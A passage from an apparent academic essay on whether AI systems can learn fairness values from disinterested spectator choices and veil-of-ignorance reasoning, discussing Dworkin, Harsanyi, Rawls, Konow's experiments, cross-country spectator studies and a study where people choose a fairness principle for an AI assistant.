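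The philosopher Daniel Hausman reaches a similar restriction by a different argument. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he rejects the idea that welfare is simply getting what one prefers. With Michael McPherson, he has defended the weaker view that preferences are fallible evidence of welfare as long as people are pursuing their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. An economist can learn something about a household's welfare from what it would pay for a flood barrier on its own river, but almost nothing from its opinion of a barrier in a distant country. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that more work is needed to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough. That objection weakens the evidence from self-interested choices, but it gives no reason to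 use disinterested ones instead.

Harsanyi separates a person's own good from their wishes for others less sharply. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he defined people's true interests by what they would want if they were fully informed, and argued that they want some things for other people's sake. Parents who make sacrifices mainly want their children's happiness, not the pleasure of having helped. Yet Chang reports that Harsanyi also came to agree with Dworkin that utilitarians should leave external preferences out of the total. These positions are compatible, because a wish can be part of someone's values even if it shouldn't be added to other people's claims.

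### One ticket and three people

Ann and Bea both want the only spare ticket to a concert, each with a strength of 10 on a common scale. Carl will be away that evening, so he has no stake, but he would like Ann to have it, also with a strength of 10. An AI that adds up all three preferences gets 20 for Ann and 10 for Bea. It has counted Ann's evening twice, once because she wants it and once because Carl wants it for her. Bea would lose even if she wanted the ticket with a strength of 15, because nobody else wants her to have it.

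The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Dworkin had this backwards. Three people have preferences, and an AI that ignores Carl's seems to undercount him. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since Carl's preference looks like a duplicate only to someone who has already decided it should not count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument rather than make it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) presents the fault as a moral inconsistency in valuing one person's preference twice, regardless of how that affects the total.

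The dispute is easier to settle once it is clear what the total is meant to measure. If it measures how well off the three people will be, Carl's preference does not belong in it, because he will be no better off whoever gets the ticket. Hart is right if the total measures how far people get their way, since Carl's preference then counts as much as anyone's. Ng and Hausman are concerned with welfare, so their case for leaving out Carl's preference is strong. Dworkin's case also rests on his view that nobody's share should depend on how much other people care about them.

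### Learning Carl's moral view

A defender of disinterested evidence can reply that nobody needs to add Carl's preference to anything. Perhaps he favours Ann because Bea went to the last concert. An AI could then treat his choice as evidence for the rule that people should take turns, and apply that rule to Ann's and Bea's claims.

Dworkin drew much the same distinction when he answered readers' letters in The New York Review of Books later in 1976. One reader had pointed out that welfare programmes seem to depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied that an official can appeal to a moral proposition, such as that equality is a civic virtue, but should not appeal to the fact that most people accept it. He argued that a welfare programme is no less just in a country where most people dislike it.

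The reply about Carl is correct about the arithmetic, as adding more people like him shows. Suppose the AI learns from his choices that missing the last concert makes a claim 50% stronger. Ann's claim rises to 15 and Bea's stays at 10. If a hundred more people agree with Carl, the AI can be more confident about the rule, but Ann's claim is still 15. If the AI had instead added Carl's preference and theirs to Ann's, at a strength of 10 each, her total would have been 1,020. Under the rule, Bea would get the ticket if she wanted it with a strength of 20, however many people sided with Ann.

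However, this works only if Carl's choice reflects a moral view, and he may just like Ann. The AI cannot tell which from a single choice. It could check whom he favours when Ann went to the last concert and Bea missed it. If he still favours Ann, his choices don't follow a rule about taking turns.

A consistent moral view can still be a bad one. Dworkin describes healthy citizens who want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. They have nothing to gain, and they would say the same about any two such strangers, so an AI could learn a consistent and racist rule from them. Rawls designed his standard for judges with cases like this in mind. He requires a competent judge to give each person's interest the care he would give his own. Having no stake in the outcome does not give a judge that care, so somebody has to decide which judges show it, and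 that decision is another normative assumption.

An AI that adopts a rule because most spectators hold it does not count Ann twice, but it still relies on what most people happen to think. Rawls argues that agreement among many competent judges is useful because their individual leanings tend to cancel out, but that a principle must then survive criticism and open discussion. On this view, a poll of spectators is a sensible place to start, but a large majority does not by itself make a rule fair.

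### When an AI adds up everyone's values

The reply works only if the AI keeps Carl's moral view out of the total, and a system could easily fail to do that. De Font-Reaulx defines values to include every outcome a person cares about, including outcomes for other people. If an AI infers a single score for each person's values in this sense, Carl's score rises when Ann gets the ticket. The sum of everyone's scores then counts Ann's evening twice, as before, even though the AI learned about Carl from a disinterested choice and calls the result his values instead of his preferences.

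The effect grows with the number of onlookers. If 10,000 people each want Ann to have the ticket with a strength of 0.01, their wishes add up to 100, ten times the strength of her own. An AI that added values in this way would favour people and causes with many sympathisers. Dworkin observes that those on the other side may be unable or unwilling to develop matching preferences.

The problem arises when an AI system combines many people's values, for example to design a bonus scheme or recommend a public policy. It does not arise when an AI acts for one person without combining values in this way. If the woman wants her charitable giving to reach strangers equally, an assistant can follow that wish.

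As a remedy, Harsanyi's 1955 distinction suggests including in the total only what people want for their own lives, and using their impartial judgments to weigh those wants. But the line is hard to draw. Dworkin admits that a white student's preference for white classmates is personal in form but often rests on contempt for black people, so no practical test could separate the two. The *Preference* entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy also records critics' doubts that a clear line exists.

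A strict line also creates the opposite problem. Chang describes environmentalists who find satisfaction in recycling. Dworkin would discount preferences that depend on moral convictions about others, so a planner who followed him would ignore that satisfaction and might try to cut back their recycling as wasted effort. Chang would instead count people's moral views about how to live their own lives and exclude their views about how others should live. Ng would also count any happiness or distress people feel for someone else. If Carl would be miserable all weekend because Ann missed the concert, his misery counts as his own loss, so he has a stake in who gets the ticket. If he merely thinks it is her turn, his opinion can help the AI decide how to weigh the two claims, but it does not make Ann's wish for the ticket any stronger.

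## Choices made for strangers

Economists use a standard experiment to find out what people think is fair when none of the money is theirs. Two strangers do some work and end up with unequal pay. A third person, the spectator, learns why the pay is unequal and may move money from one worker to the other. The spectator earns the same fee whatever they decide, and the workers are real people who are paid according to that decision.

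Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, ran a large version in the United States and Norway. They hired 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and matched them in pairs in which one worker started with $6 and the other with nothing. The researchers then recruited 1,000 adults in each country, representative of the population in age, gender and region, and gave each adult a pair to decide about.

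Each spectator was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the luck condition, a lottery had picked the worker who got the $6. In the merit condition, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. In the efficiency condition, a lottery had again picked the winner, but the loser received only $1 for every $2 the spectator took from the winner.

The researchers compared decisions using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. For two people, it is the gap between their payments divided by the total. If one worker gets $6 and the other gets nothing, the Gini is 1. A split of $4.50 and $1.50 gives 0.5, and an equal split gives 0.

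### Spectators and stakeholders compared

Spectators are worth consulting only if they decide differently from people who have something to gain. Croson and Konow (2009), in *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, tested this with 300 students. In the first stage, two students, X and Y, had $10 between them. X chose the division in some pairs, and the researchers drew it at random in others. The researchers then announced another $20, which either Y or a spectator would divide. The spectator received a fixed fee of $20. Whoever decided said how much X should get after each of six possible first-stage divisions, without knowing which one had occurred.

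Punishment is how much less X gets after choosing to be stingy than after a random draw with the same result, and reward is how much more X gets after choosing to be generous. The table gives the average amount X received, out of $20.

| What Y got in the first stage | Y decides | Spectator decides |
|---|---|---|
| $4 or less, at random | $6.19 | $7.78 |
| $4 or less, by X's choice | $3.67 | $5.92 |
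| $6 or more, at random | $10.28 | $12.49 |
| $6 or more, by X's choice | $9.32 | $13.39 |

The Ys punished a stingy X by $2.52, while the spectators punished him by $1.86. When X had been generous, the spectators added 90 cents, while the Ys gave 96 cents less than they gave after a lucky draw. Croson and Konow conclude that stakeholders punish more and reward less than spectators who act for them. Adam Smith had predicted that an onlooker would be more grateful for a kindness than the person who received it.

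The averages fit this conclusion, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. Only 30 people decided in each condition, and their answers varied a lot, so the 66-cent difference in punishment could easily be due to chance and the $1.86 difference in rewards is borderline. The statistical test behind the conclusion compared how much stakeholders and spectators gave X overall, and stakeholders gave less even when X had done nothing to deserve it.

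That general difference is much better established. After random divisions, spectators gave X an average of $10.13 and the Ys gave $8.23. After divisions that X had chosen, spectators gave $9.66 and the Ys gave $6.49. Having a stake therefore reduced the amount given to X by about 10 percent of the $20 after random divisions and 16 percent after chosen ones. Many Ys contributed to this difference, not just a few greedy ones. After the chosen divisions, 13 of the 30 Ys gave less than the least generous spectator, though only one gave X nothing on average.

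The spectators also agreed with each other far more than the Ys did. After random divisions, the standard deviation of their average gifts was 41 cents, compared with $2.45 among the Ys. The spectators mostly gave X whatever would leave the two students with equal totals over both stages. So at least in this simple setting, removing the stake took away a large bias and left a fairly consistent idea of fairness, as the proposal needs.

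### Whether facts bring spectators together

Konow claims that spectators agree more as they learn more of the relevant facts. He thinks they share a set of values and differ mainly because they fill gaps in their knowledge with different assumptions. If he is right, an AI could get closer to a common standard by informing people better.

Konow wrote eight cases about matters such as welfare payments, pollution and hospital budgets, and 1,383 students took part in the wider project. Each case had a short version and a longer version with extra facts, and more than 100 students answered each one. In one case, a regulator had to decide how far a pulp mill should cut the waste it put into a river, when deeper cuts would eliminate jobs. The longer version listed the effects of each level of cuts. A 60 percent cut would make the river safe for swimming but eliminate 20 jobs, while stopping the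 waste completely would close the mill and put all 400 employees out of work.

Students who read the short version wanted a cut of 42.1 percent on average, and those who read the longer one wanted 60.1 percent. The standard deviation of their answers fell from about 25 percentage points to 16. Answers became less spread out in all eight cases, and the change was statistically significant in seven.

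An alternative explanation is that the students simply picked numbers out of the text. More than half did so in the pollution and hospital cases, but in the other six cases, 31 percent or fewer chose a number that the added text implied. Konow's best evidence against this explanation is a case about a media merger, where the spread fell by more than a quarter even though the added passage contained no figures. In another case, the extra facts included a recommendation from a company's financial analysts, so some students may have been deferring to experts.

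His definition of "relevant" is another possible weakness. He counted a fact as relevant if it significantly shifted the average answer, and he found such facts partly by trial and error. A shift is easier to detect when answers are close together, so this procedure slightly favours facts that make people's answers more similar. The shifts were mostly large, though, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

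People with a stake can respond to a fact differently depending on whether it helps their case. *Blind Spots* (Konow 2005) reanalysed nine paid experiments, including one in which two players bargained over lottery tickets. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so an equal split of the tickets gave them unequal expected winnings. Telling the $20 player about the other's smaller prize made no significant difference to the bargain. Telling the $5 player about the larger prize made the bargain fairer, because that player now had an argument for more tickets.

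In a later experiment with written cases, *The Moral High Ground* (Konow, 2008) found no bias among spectators. Relevant information reduced stakeholders' bias until it was no longer statistically detectable, while irrelevant information reduced it only partly. So an AI trying to learn what the woman thinks is fair may be able to tell her more about the case instead of removing her stake.

### From two countries to sixty

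Konow's students probably had much in common already, so a comparison across countries is a harder test of whether spectators share a standard.

Researchers usually sort the answers into three views, similar to those of the Norwegian business students. Egalitarians accept neither luck nor performance as a reason for unequal pay, libertarians accept both if nobody broke the rules, and meritocrats accept performance but not luck. Each spectator decides only one case, which isn't enough to show which view that person holds. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) explains how to estimate what share of a country's people hold each view.

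Suppose that 30 of every 100 spectators accept unequal pay after a lottery. These are the libertarians. Suppose also that in a separate group, 70 of every 100 accept it when one worker performed better. The 30 who still equalise pay are the egalitarians. Because spectators were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups should hold much the same views. The additional 40 who accept inequality when performance is the cause must then be the meritocrats.

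Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used this method to estimate that 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians are meritocrats. The countries differed much more in the other two groups, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway. Across all conditions, the average Gini coefficient after participants made their choices was 0.43 for the Americans and 0.24 for the Norwegians. In both countries, conservatives accepted more inequality than other people, but the gap between the countries was larger than the political gap within either. The cost of redistribution had almost no effect on participants' choices.

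The same researchers, joined by Erik Sørensen, then ran the experiment in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) released the results as a discussion paper, *Fairness Across the World*, and the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in September 2026. More than 65,000 people took part, in countries that hold about 80 percent of the world's population. The researchers adjusted the $6 to local prices, and each decision concerned a different pair of real workers. In the plan that Almås and colleagues (2019) registered in advance, spectators learn that their choice, unlike an answer to an ordinary survey question, has real consequences.

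Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that about half of the spectators worldwide were meritocrats, around 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. It gives an average Gini of 0.366 when luck decided who was paid, 0.678 when performance did, and 0.417 when luck did but redistribution wasted half of the money transferred. The difference in performance therefore raised the accepted inequality by about 0.31, and the cost of redistribution raised it by about 0.05. In draft slides, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) had put the effect of performance at 0.26, still five times the effect of cost. Only about a third of the countries showed a clear effect of cost.

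Countries differed most in how people treated inequality caused by luck. After a lottery, participants in Norway left the least inequality and those in China the most. *Luck or merit?*, a research news release from AlphaGalileo, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. By the method above, more than half of the people in each country would be libertarians. Il Sole 24 Ore gives only 35 to 40 percent for China and parts of East Asia, so the newspaper's shares are best read as approximate. Meritocrats are still clearly most common in rich Western countries, and learning that one worker had performed better clearly changed people's decisions least in India and China.

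Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that he regards meritocracy as a Western idea, not a global one. In a follow-up with children as young as five, Chinese children accepted luck almost as much as Chinese adults did, while Norwegian children accepted it hardly at all. Tungodden also said the comparison is difficult because people in some cultures do not believe in luck and think that everything happens for a reason. A spectator who believes this may think the lottery winner was meant to win, and is then answering a different question from a Norwegian who sees the win as chance.

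### Many moral views instead of one

These results matter to anyone who hopes disinterested choices will reveal what humanity values. None of the 65,000 spectators stood to gain from their decision, but they still disagreed about whether a lottery winner should keep the money. Self-interest cannot directly explain that disagreement.

Konow could reply that the spectators knew too little. They knew why one worker had been paid and what redistribution would cost, but nothing about who the workers were or what they needed. He argues elsewhere that people fall back on simple rules such as equal shares when a case contains few facts. On this view, Norwegians and Chinese people may have different fallback rules and still agree about more detailed cases. Researchers could test this by adding facts to the lottery case in both countries and seeing whether the answers converge. The reply is speculative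 until someone does, and Konow would also have to explain why people who knew exactly how the inequality arose drew opposite conclusions from it.

If an AI averaged the spectators' choices to settle their disagreement, it could arrive at a division that none of them chose. Suppose half of the spectators would give the lottery loser $3 and the other half would give nothing. The average is $1.50, which both sides may consider unfair. The designers would also have to make another normative assumption about whether to count every country or every person equally. Counting countries equally gives Norway as much influence as India, while counting people equally lets China and India together dominate the result.

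The proposal is more convincing when an AI serves one person. If the woman divides strangers' money evenly, her choice is evidence of her view, whatever people in other countries think. But national figures would be a poor substitute for asking her. Even if the AI knew she was Norwegian, it could not assume she was a meritocrat, since more than half of the Norwegians in the earlier study were not.

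An AI would also need to separate a person's view of fairness from her beliefs about the facts. Two meritocrats can disagree about taxes because one thinks the rich worked for their money and the other thinks they were lucky. The experiment avoids this problem by telling spectators what caused the inequality, but people making everyday choices rarely know the cause. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that mistakes in reasoning about uncertain causes can then hide what people believe is fair. A meritocrat who ignores evidence that a worker performed well may equalise the pay, and an AI that saw only her choice would take her for an egalitarian. Another may forget how often high pay is due to luck, treat it as proof of good work and leave it alone, and the AI would take her for a libertarian.

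### How a tick box changed the answers

Everything so far assumes that spectators' decisions reflect views they already hold. Telle and Tjøtta (2023) found in *Context and preferences for equality in the spectator game* that a small change to the form can alter those decisions considerably.

Researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk in 2021. Two workers had each turned down a safe payment of $1.40 for an even chance of winning $4 or nothing, and one had won and the other had lost. In the ordinary version, 106 spectators typed in how much of the $4 to move to the loser, and they could type zero. In the other version, 100 spectators first ticked either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who ticked the first option then entered an amount. Both groups could produce the same outcomes.

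The share who left the winner with everything rose from 12.3 to 38.0 percent. The share who split the money equally fell from 41.5 to 31.0 percent, and the average transfer dropped from 42 to 25 percent of the money. An earlier run with slightly different procedures produced a drop of about the same size.

The tick box moved the average by 17 percent of the money. In Croson and Konow's experiment, a personal stake moved it by 10 to 16 percent. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were different, but it suggests that elicitation bias can be as large as the stake bias the method is designed to remove. If the woman who split the money evenly between strangers would have split it 67–33 on another form, we learn very little about her self-interest by subtracting the even split from her 70–30 split.

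Telle and Tjøtta consider several explanations. Spectators who prefer inequality may be embarrassed to type a zero and find it easier to tick a box. The extra step may give people time to think. It may also suggest that the researchers consider it proper to leave the money alone. Some people may have wanted to save time, although both groups took about equally long on average. Depending on which explanation is right, the tick box either distorts people's views or lets them express views they would be reluctant to express on the ordinary form.

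The spectators' own reasons somewhat favour the second possibility. Of the 38 who left the money alone after seeing the tick box, 31 or 33, depending on who classified the answers, referred to the rules of the game. One wrote, "I don't think it's my right to interfere." Most of those who equalised talked about the outcome instead. Perhaps many people believe both that equal outcomes are good and that one should not undo a fair gamble, and the form affects which they think of first. But people can also easily make up a respectable reason afterwards.

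The layout of the options may also have raised the number of people who look like libertarians in the global figures. In the slides from 2020, "Leave it as it is" comes first, followed by the options to redistribute, which is closer to the tick box than to the blank field. The contrast between China and Norway is more reliable, because participants in both countries saw the same options. It would be misleading only if the layout influenced people much more in one country than in the other.

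### Whether spectators follow other people

A spectator with no money at stake may still want others to think well of them, and so choose what they expect everyone else to choose. In Croson and Konow's experiment, the researcher could link each decision to a student, but the other students could not. Konow's written cases were more private, because even he could not trace a form to the person who filled it in.

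Croson and Konow interpret the close agreement among their spectators as a sign that the spectators act on common social norms. The agreement is equally consistent with each spectator being convinced that equal totals were fair, or with each guessing that equal totals were the expected answer. Smith's theory is compatible with both explanations, because he thought that people learn what is proper from other people's praise and blame, but also want to deserve the praise.

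None of these experiments varied what spectators knew about one another's choices, so they offer only indirect evidence of copying, such as the effect of the analysts' recommendation in Konow's company case or of a tick box that may suggest an answer. A direct test would tell some spectators that most people had equalised and others that most had left the money alone, using true results from different groups. If decisions moved towards the reported majority, researchers would still have to find out why. Spectators who are unsure what is fair might reasonably treat other people's judgments as evidence, while others might be afraid of standing out. Those who are afraid should return to their own view once nobody can see their choice.

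An AI risks counting the same opinion many times. Agreement among 1,000 spectators is strong evidence if each reached the view independently. But if 990 of them followed the other ten, the AI has only the views of ten people and a good estimate of how strongly the rest conform.

### What defenders of the method say

Critics of the method sometimes suspect that spectators hardly think about their decisions, since the outcome does not affect them. Croson and Konow answer that careless people would choose at random or follow a very simple rule. Their spectators instead adjusted the second division to the first, took account of whether X had acted on purpose, and were more consistent than the stakeholders. But in the ordinary version of the tick-box experiment, 12 of the 106 spectators moved all the money to the loser, compared with only one person in the other version. It is hard to think of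 a principle of fairness that recommends merely reversing the inequality, and some of the 12 probably misread the task.

Defenders can also point out that the method is mainly meant for comparisons. If a form makes everyone a little more likely to leave the money alone, it does so after both a lottery and a contest, so the difference between the two stays the same. This argument works better for the finding that performance matters more than cost than for the estimated shares of libertarians and meritocrats. Suppose that 12 of 100 spectators leave the pay unequal after a lottery and 60 do so after a contest, which implies 12 percent libertarians and 48 percent meritocrats. If a tick box adds 26 people in the first case but only 10 in the second, because fewer are left to persuade, the same population appears to have 38 percent libertarians and 32 percent meritocrats.

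Another defence is that the choices are related to people's views and circumstances outside the experiment. In the global study, spectators who left less inequality between the two workers also wanted their governments to redistribute more, and spectators in countries with more unequal incomes left more inequality. If a decision about $6 depended only on the layout of a form, it would not be connected with people's politics in this way. But the decisions could still reflect self-interest. A rich person may have come to think inequality is fair because it suits them, and then apply that belief to two strangers, much as Konow's better-paid students seem to have done.

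Telle and Tjøtta draw on Smith for a more radical answer, that the context is part of what people judge. Taking money from one stranger to give to another may be right if someone has asked you to divide it and wrong if you step in uninvited. If so, people filling in the blank field and people ticking the box are answering two different moral questions, and the same person can answer them differently without self-contradiction. An AI would then need to know which of the two resembles the decision it faces. When it divides a bonus pool that has not yet been paid out, the woman's answer on the blank form is probably the better guide. Her answer to the tick box may be more relevant when it considers taking back money that people already have, even if the amounts are the same.

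## Choices made without knowing one's own position

Unlike a spectator, someone behind a veil of ignorance has a stake in the outcome, but doesn't know which choice would benefit them. In Rawls's version, the original position, people must agree on principles of justice for their society without knowing their own class, talents or history. They still know the general facts of psychology, economics and biology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, and they know of some fundamental interests that everyone shares. They choose the theory that best serves those interests from a list of theories of justice.

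Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes the parties in Rawls's original position as rational people who care only about their own interests and those of their descendants. Harsanyi had used the same device before Rawls, in his own account of ethical preferences, and thought it a powerful way to clarify what justice is. The two men disagreed about what a sensible person would choose in that position, and Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, trace the disagreement to how each treats uncertainty.

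### Two rules for choosing behind the veil

Suppose three people will live under either policy A, which gives 10 to two of them and 1 to the third, or policy B, which gives 6 to each. The chooser will be one of the three but does not know which.

Harsanyi's rule is to assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the policy with the highest expected utility, which here means the highest average well-being. Policy A averages (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7 and policy B averages 6, so the chooser should pick A. Rawls's rule, maximin, is to pick the policy under which the worst-off person does best. That person gets 1 under A and 6 under B, so the chooser should pick B. Applied to a whole society, maximin leads to what Rawls calls the difference principle, which is to judge institutions by how well the least advantaged people do under them. In his full theory, equal basic liberties take priority over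 this principle.

Harsanyi's rule favours A only if the numbers measure well-being. If they are thousands of euros, the tenth thousand is probably worth less to a person than the second. Taking the square root of each payoff before averaging is a simple way to allow for this. The table uses these square roots and adds a policy C, which gives everyone 2.

| Policy | Payoffs | Average | Average of square roots | Worst position |
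|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 7 | 2.44 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 2.45 | 6 |
| C | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

If we average the square roots of the payoffs, B narrowly beats A. Someone who chooses B may therefore be following Rawls, or may be a follower of Harsanyi who dislikes risk. A choice between A and C separates the two rules better. Maximin favours C, because its lowest payoff is 2 and A's is 1, while A is far higher on both averages.

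Harsanyi rejects maximin because of verdicts like this. He imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids it, however small the risk and however good the job. Maximin would also forbid ever crossing a street. Harsanyi allows that maximin often leads to sensible choices, but only where maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones.

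Harsanyi's moral examples are less decisive. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is obviously less fortunate, and that common sense favours the other. But whichever patient goes without will die now, so the worst outcome is equally bad either way. Harsanyi reports that Rawls breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst positions. That comparison favours the otherwise healthy patient, who would live for decades. Harsanyi gets the opposite answer because he ranks the patients before treatment instead of after it.

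Rawls accepted that his principle sometimes requires large sacrifices for small gains to the worst-off. He thought this followed from Kant's demand to treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a scarce resource is not using them as a means. If it were, he argued, giving absolute priority to the worst-off would use everyone else as a means.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Without that assumption, there is no special reason to judge policy A by its average of 7. Rawls expects people to choose cautiously when they might end up in the worst position. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes that caution to pessimism and a dislike of risk and unknown odds. If so, a theory of justice would depend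 on a psychological trait.

Buchak accepts this dependence and builds a theory on it in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. In her theory, everyone's well-being counts, but the well-being of the relatively worse-off counts for more because of people's attitudes to risk behind the veil. Suppose the worst-off person has a weight of 3, the next 2 and the best-off 1. Policy A then scores (3 + 20 + 10)/6 = 5.5, which is lower than B's 6. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, A scores 6.25 and ranks above B.

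### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tested the veil on a question about AI. The researchers recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some with many trees and others with few. Participants expected a bonus that grew with every tree harvested. The other players were all computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

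Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow in deciding which players' harvests to increase. Under the maximising principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", the assistant went to the fields with the most trees. Under the other, it collected trees for the players most disadvantaged at the start of the round. People in the control group knew their own field when they chose, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

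Helping the players in the richest fields produced more trees in total, so someone with an equal chance of getting any field could expect a larger bonus on average under the maximising principle. Most people behind the veil still chose to help the worst-off. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, their own summary of the research, Gabriel and McKee (2023) describe a chart in which almost three-quarters did so. The description gives two inconsistent figures for the control group, almost a quarter and about half of the veil group's share.

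The research paper compares the groups by their odds of choosing to help the worst-off. An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if 50 of every 100 people in the control group made that choice, about 72 of every 100 behind the veil would.

| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Odds ratio, veil against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Basic, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 |
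| 3 | Played in real time with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

The first study's figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

Gabriel and McKee write that the pattern emerged in all five versions, but it was not statistically reliable in the fifth. Participants in that version saw bar charts of what each principle would do for each player, with no description in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people reason less about morality when they aren't given the principles in words. Alternatively, the word "disadvantaged" may have invited sympathy in the earlier studies. The control groups in those studies read the same word, so it cannot have produced the difference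 by itself, but it may have more influence on people who have no obvious interest to follow. The fifth study had only 196 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate effect.

### Fairness or caution

Weidinger and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, then measured their politics and their willingness to take risks. In the first study, attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Political position accounted for 2.5 percent on a liberal–conservative scale and 1.0 percent on a left–right scale. Unprompted mentions of fairness or equality accounted for 51.2 percent. The researchers conclude that the veil mainly makes people think about fairness.

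The low figure for politics is encouraging for anyone who wants principles that people with different views could accept. The figure for fairness is harder to interpret because participants gave their reasons after choosing. Someone who has just told an AI to help the disadvantaged can easily cite fairness as the reason, while someone who chose to maximise the harvest cannot. Part of the 51.2 percent may therefore reflect how well fairness fits the choice as an explanation, rather than what caused the choice. One participant noted that the field was still unknown, then said, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." This person seems to have turned to fairness because they could not tell which choice would benefit them.

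The study with bots also complicates the researchers' conclusion. Participants knew that no other human could benefit from their choice, yet those behind the veil still favoured the worst-off more than the control group did. Some people may apply a habit of fairness even when their choice affects no other person. Caution could also explain the result, since helping the poorest field protects someone who might get it, but attitude to risk accounted for only 8.9 percent of the variation in that study, compared with 29.8 percent for mentions of fairness.

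Weidinger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch that tested more directly whether choices behind a veil reflect more than caution about one's own prospects. She compared people behind a veil whose decision affected others with people whose decision affected only themselves. People gave more priority to the worst position when somebody else might end up in it. Caution about their own prospects would be the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.

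### Whether choices held once positions were known

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each participant to a field again, told them which it was, and asked which principle they would choose for another round. This second choice is revealing for participants whose first choice had benefited them but would now cost them money. Among these participants in the second study, 66 percent of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the worst-off did so again, compared with 30 percent in the control group. Of those who had chosen to maximise, only 29 percent in the veil group and 33 percent in the control group did so again.

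The two groups contained different kinds of people by this stage, so the result does not show that the veil commits people to a principle. Anyone in the control group who had chosen to help the worst-off and gained by it had known beforehand that they would gain. Many of them presumably chose this principle for the money and changed their minds when another choice would earn them more. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen it for that reason, so those who did choose it would have included a larger share of true supporters even if the veil had changed no one's values.

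This doesn't explain why the maximisers behind the veil gave up their principle so readily. Perhaps they had taken a reasonable bet on the higher average, as Harsanyi's rule recommends, and felt no commitment to the principle once the bet was over. If so, the choices made behind the veil included both moral views and gambles, which an AI should treat differently.

The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by a principle, and some may have wanted to look consistent. Veil and control groups did not differ reliably on this test in the study with bots or the one with abstract labels. Weidinger and Gabriel said in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023) that the research was a proof of concept with a fairly small British sample, and that experiments like theirs cannot replace democratic decisions about AI.

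### Veil reasoning and the greater good

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) seem to have found the opposite in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Their participants became more willing to choose whatever did the most good in total, as one would expect from Harsanyi.

Huang and her co-authors asked participants to reason behind the veil of ignorance before judging moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six and said whether, for purely selfish reasons, they would want the sixth person pushed. Their chance of living would be five in six with the push and one in six without it. They then judged the ordinary version, which doesn't mention who they might be, and approved of pushing more often than people who had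 not done the exercise.

The same happened with a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation. Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) describes the donation, in which participants could send $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India or to one that would cure one person in the United States. The veil group first imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians and a one-in-three chance of being the American. They chose the Indian charity more often than the other participants did.

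An exercise like this also makes people do arithmetic and imagine themselves in someone else's place, and either could have changed their answers. Huang and colleagues therefore gave a comparison group a similar exercise with the odds reversed. For a car that must kill either nine pedestrians or its one passenger, this group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Afterwards, they were less likely than the veil group to approve of sacrificing the passenger, although they had done just as much arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on thinking impartially.

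### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they appear to, because maximin does not count against the greater good in these dilemmas. On the footbridge, someone dies whatever happens, so the worst position is equally bad under both options. Rawls's tie-break then compares the second-worst positions. It favours pushing, as Harsanyi's average does, because the second-worst-off person then lives instead of dying. If blindness is equally bad in both countries, the tie-break also favours the Indian charity, because one person stays blind instead of two.

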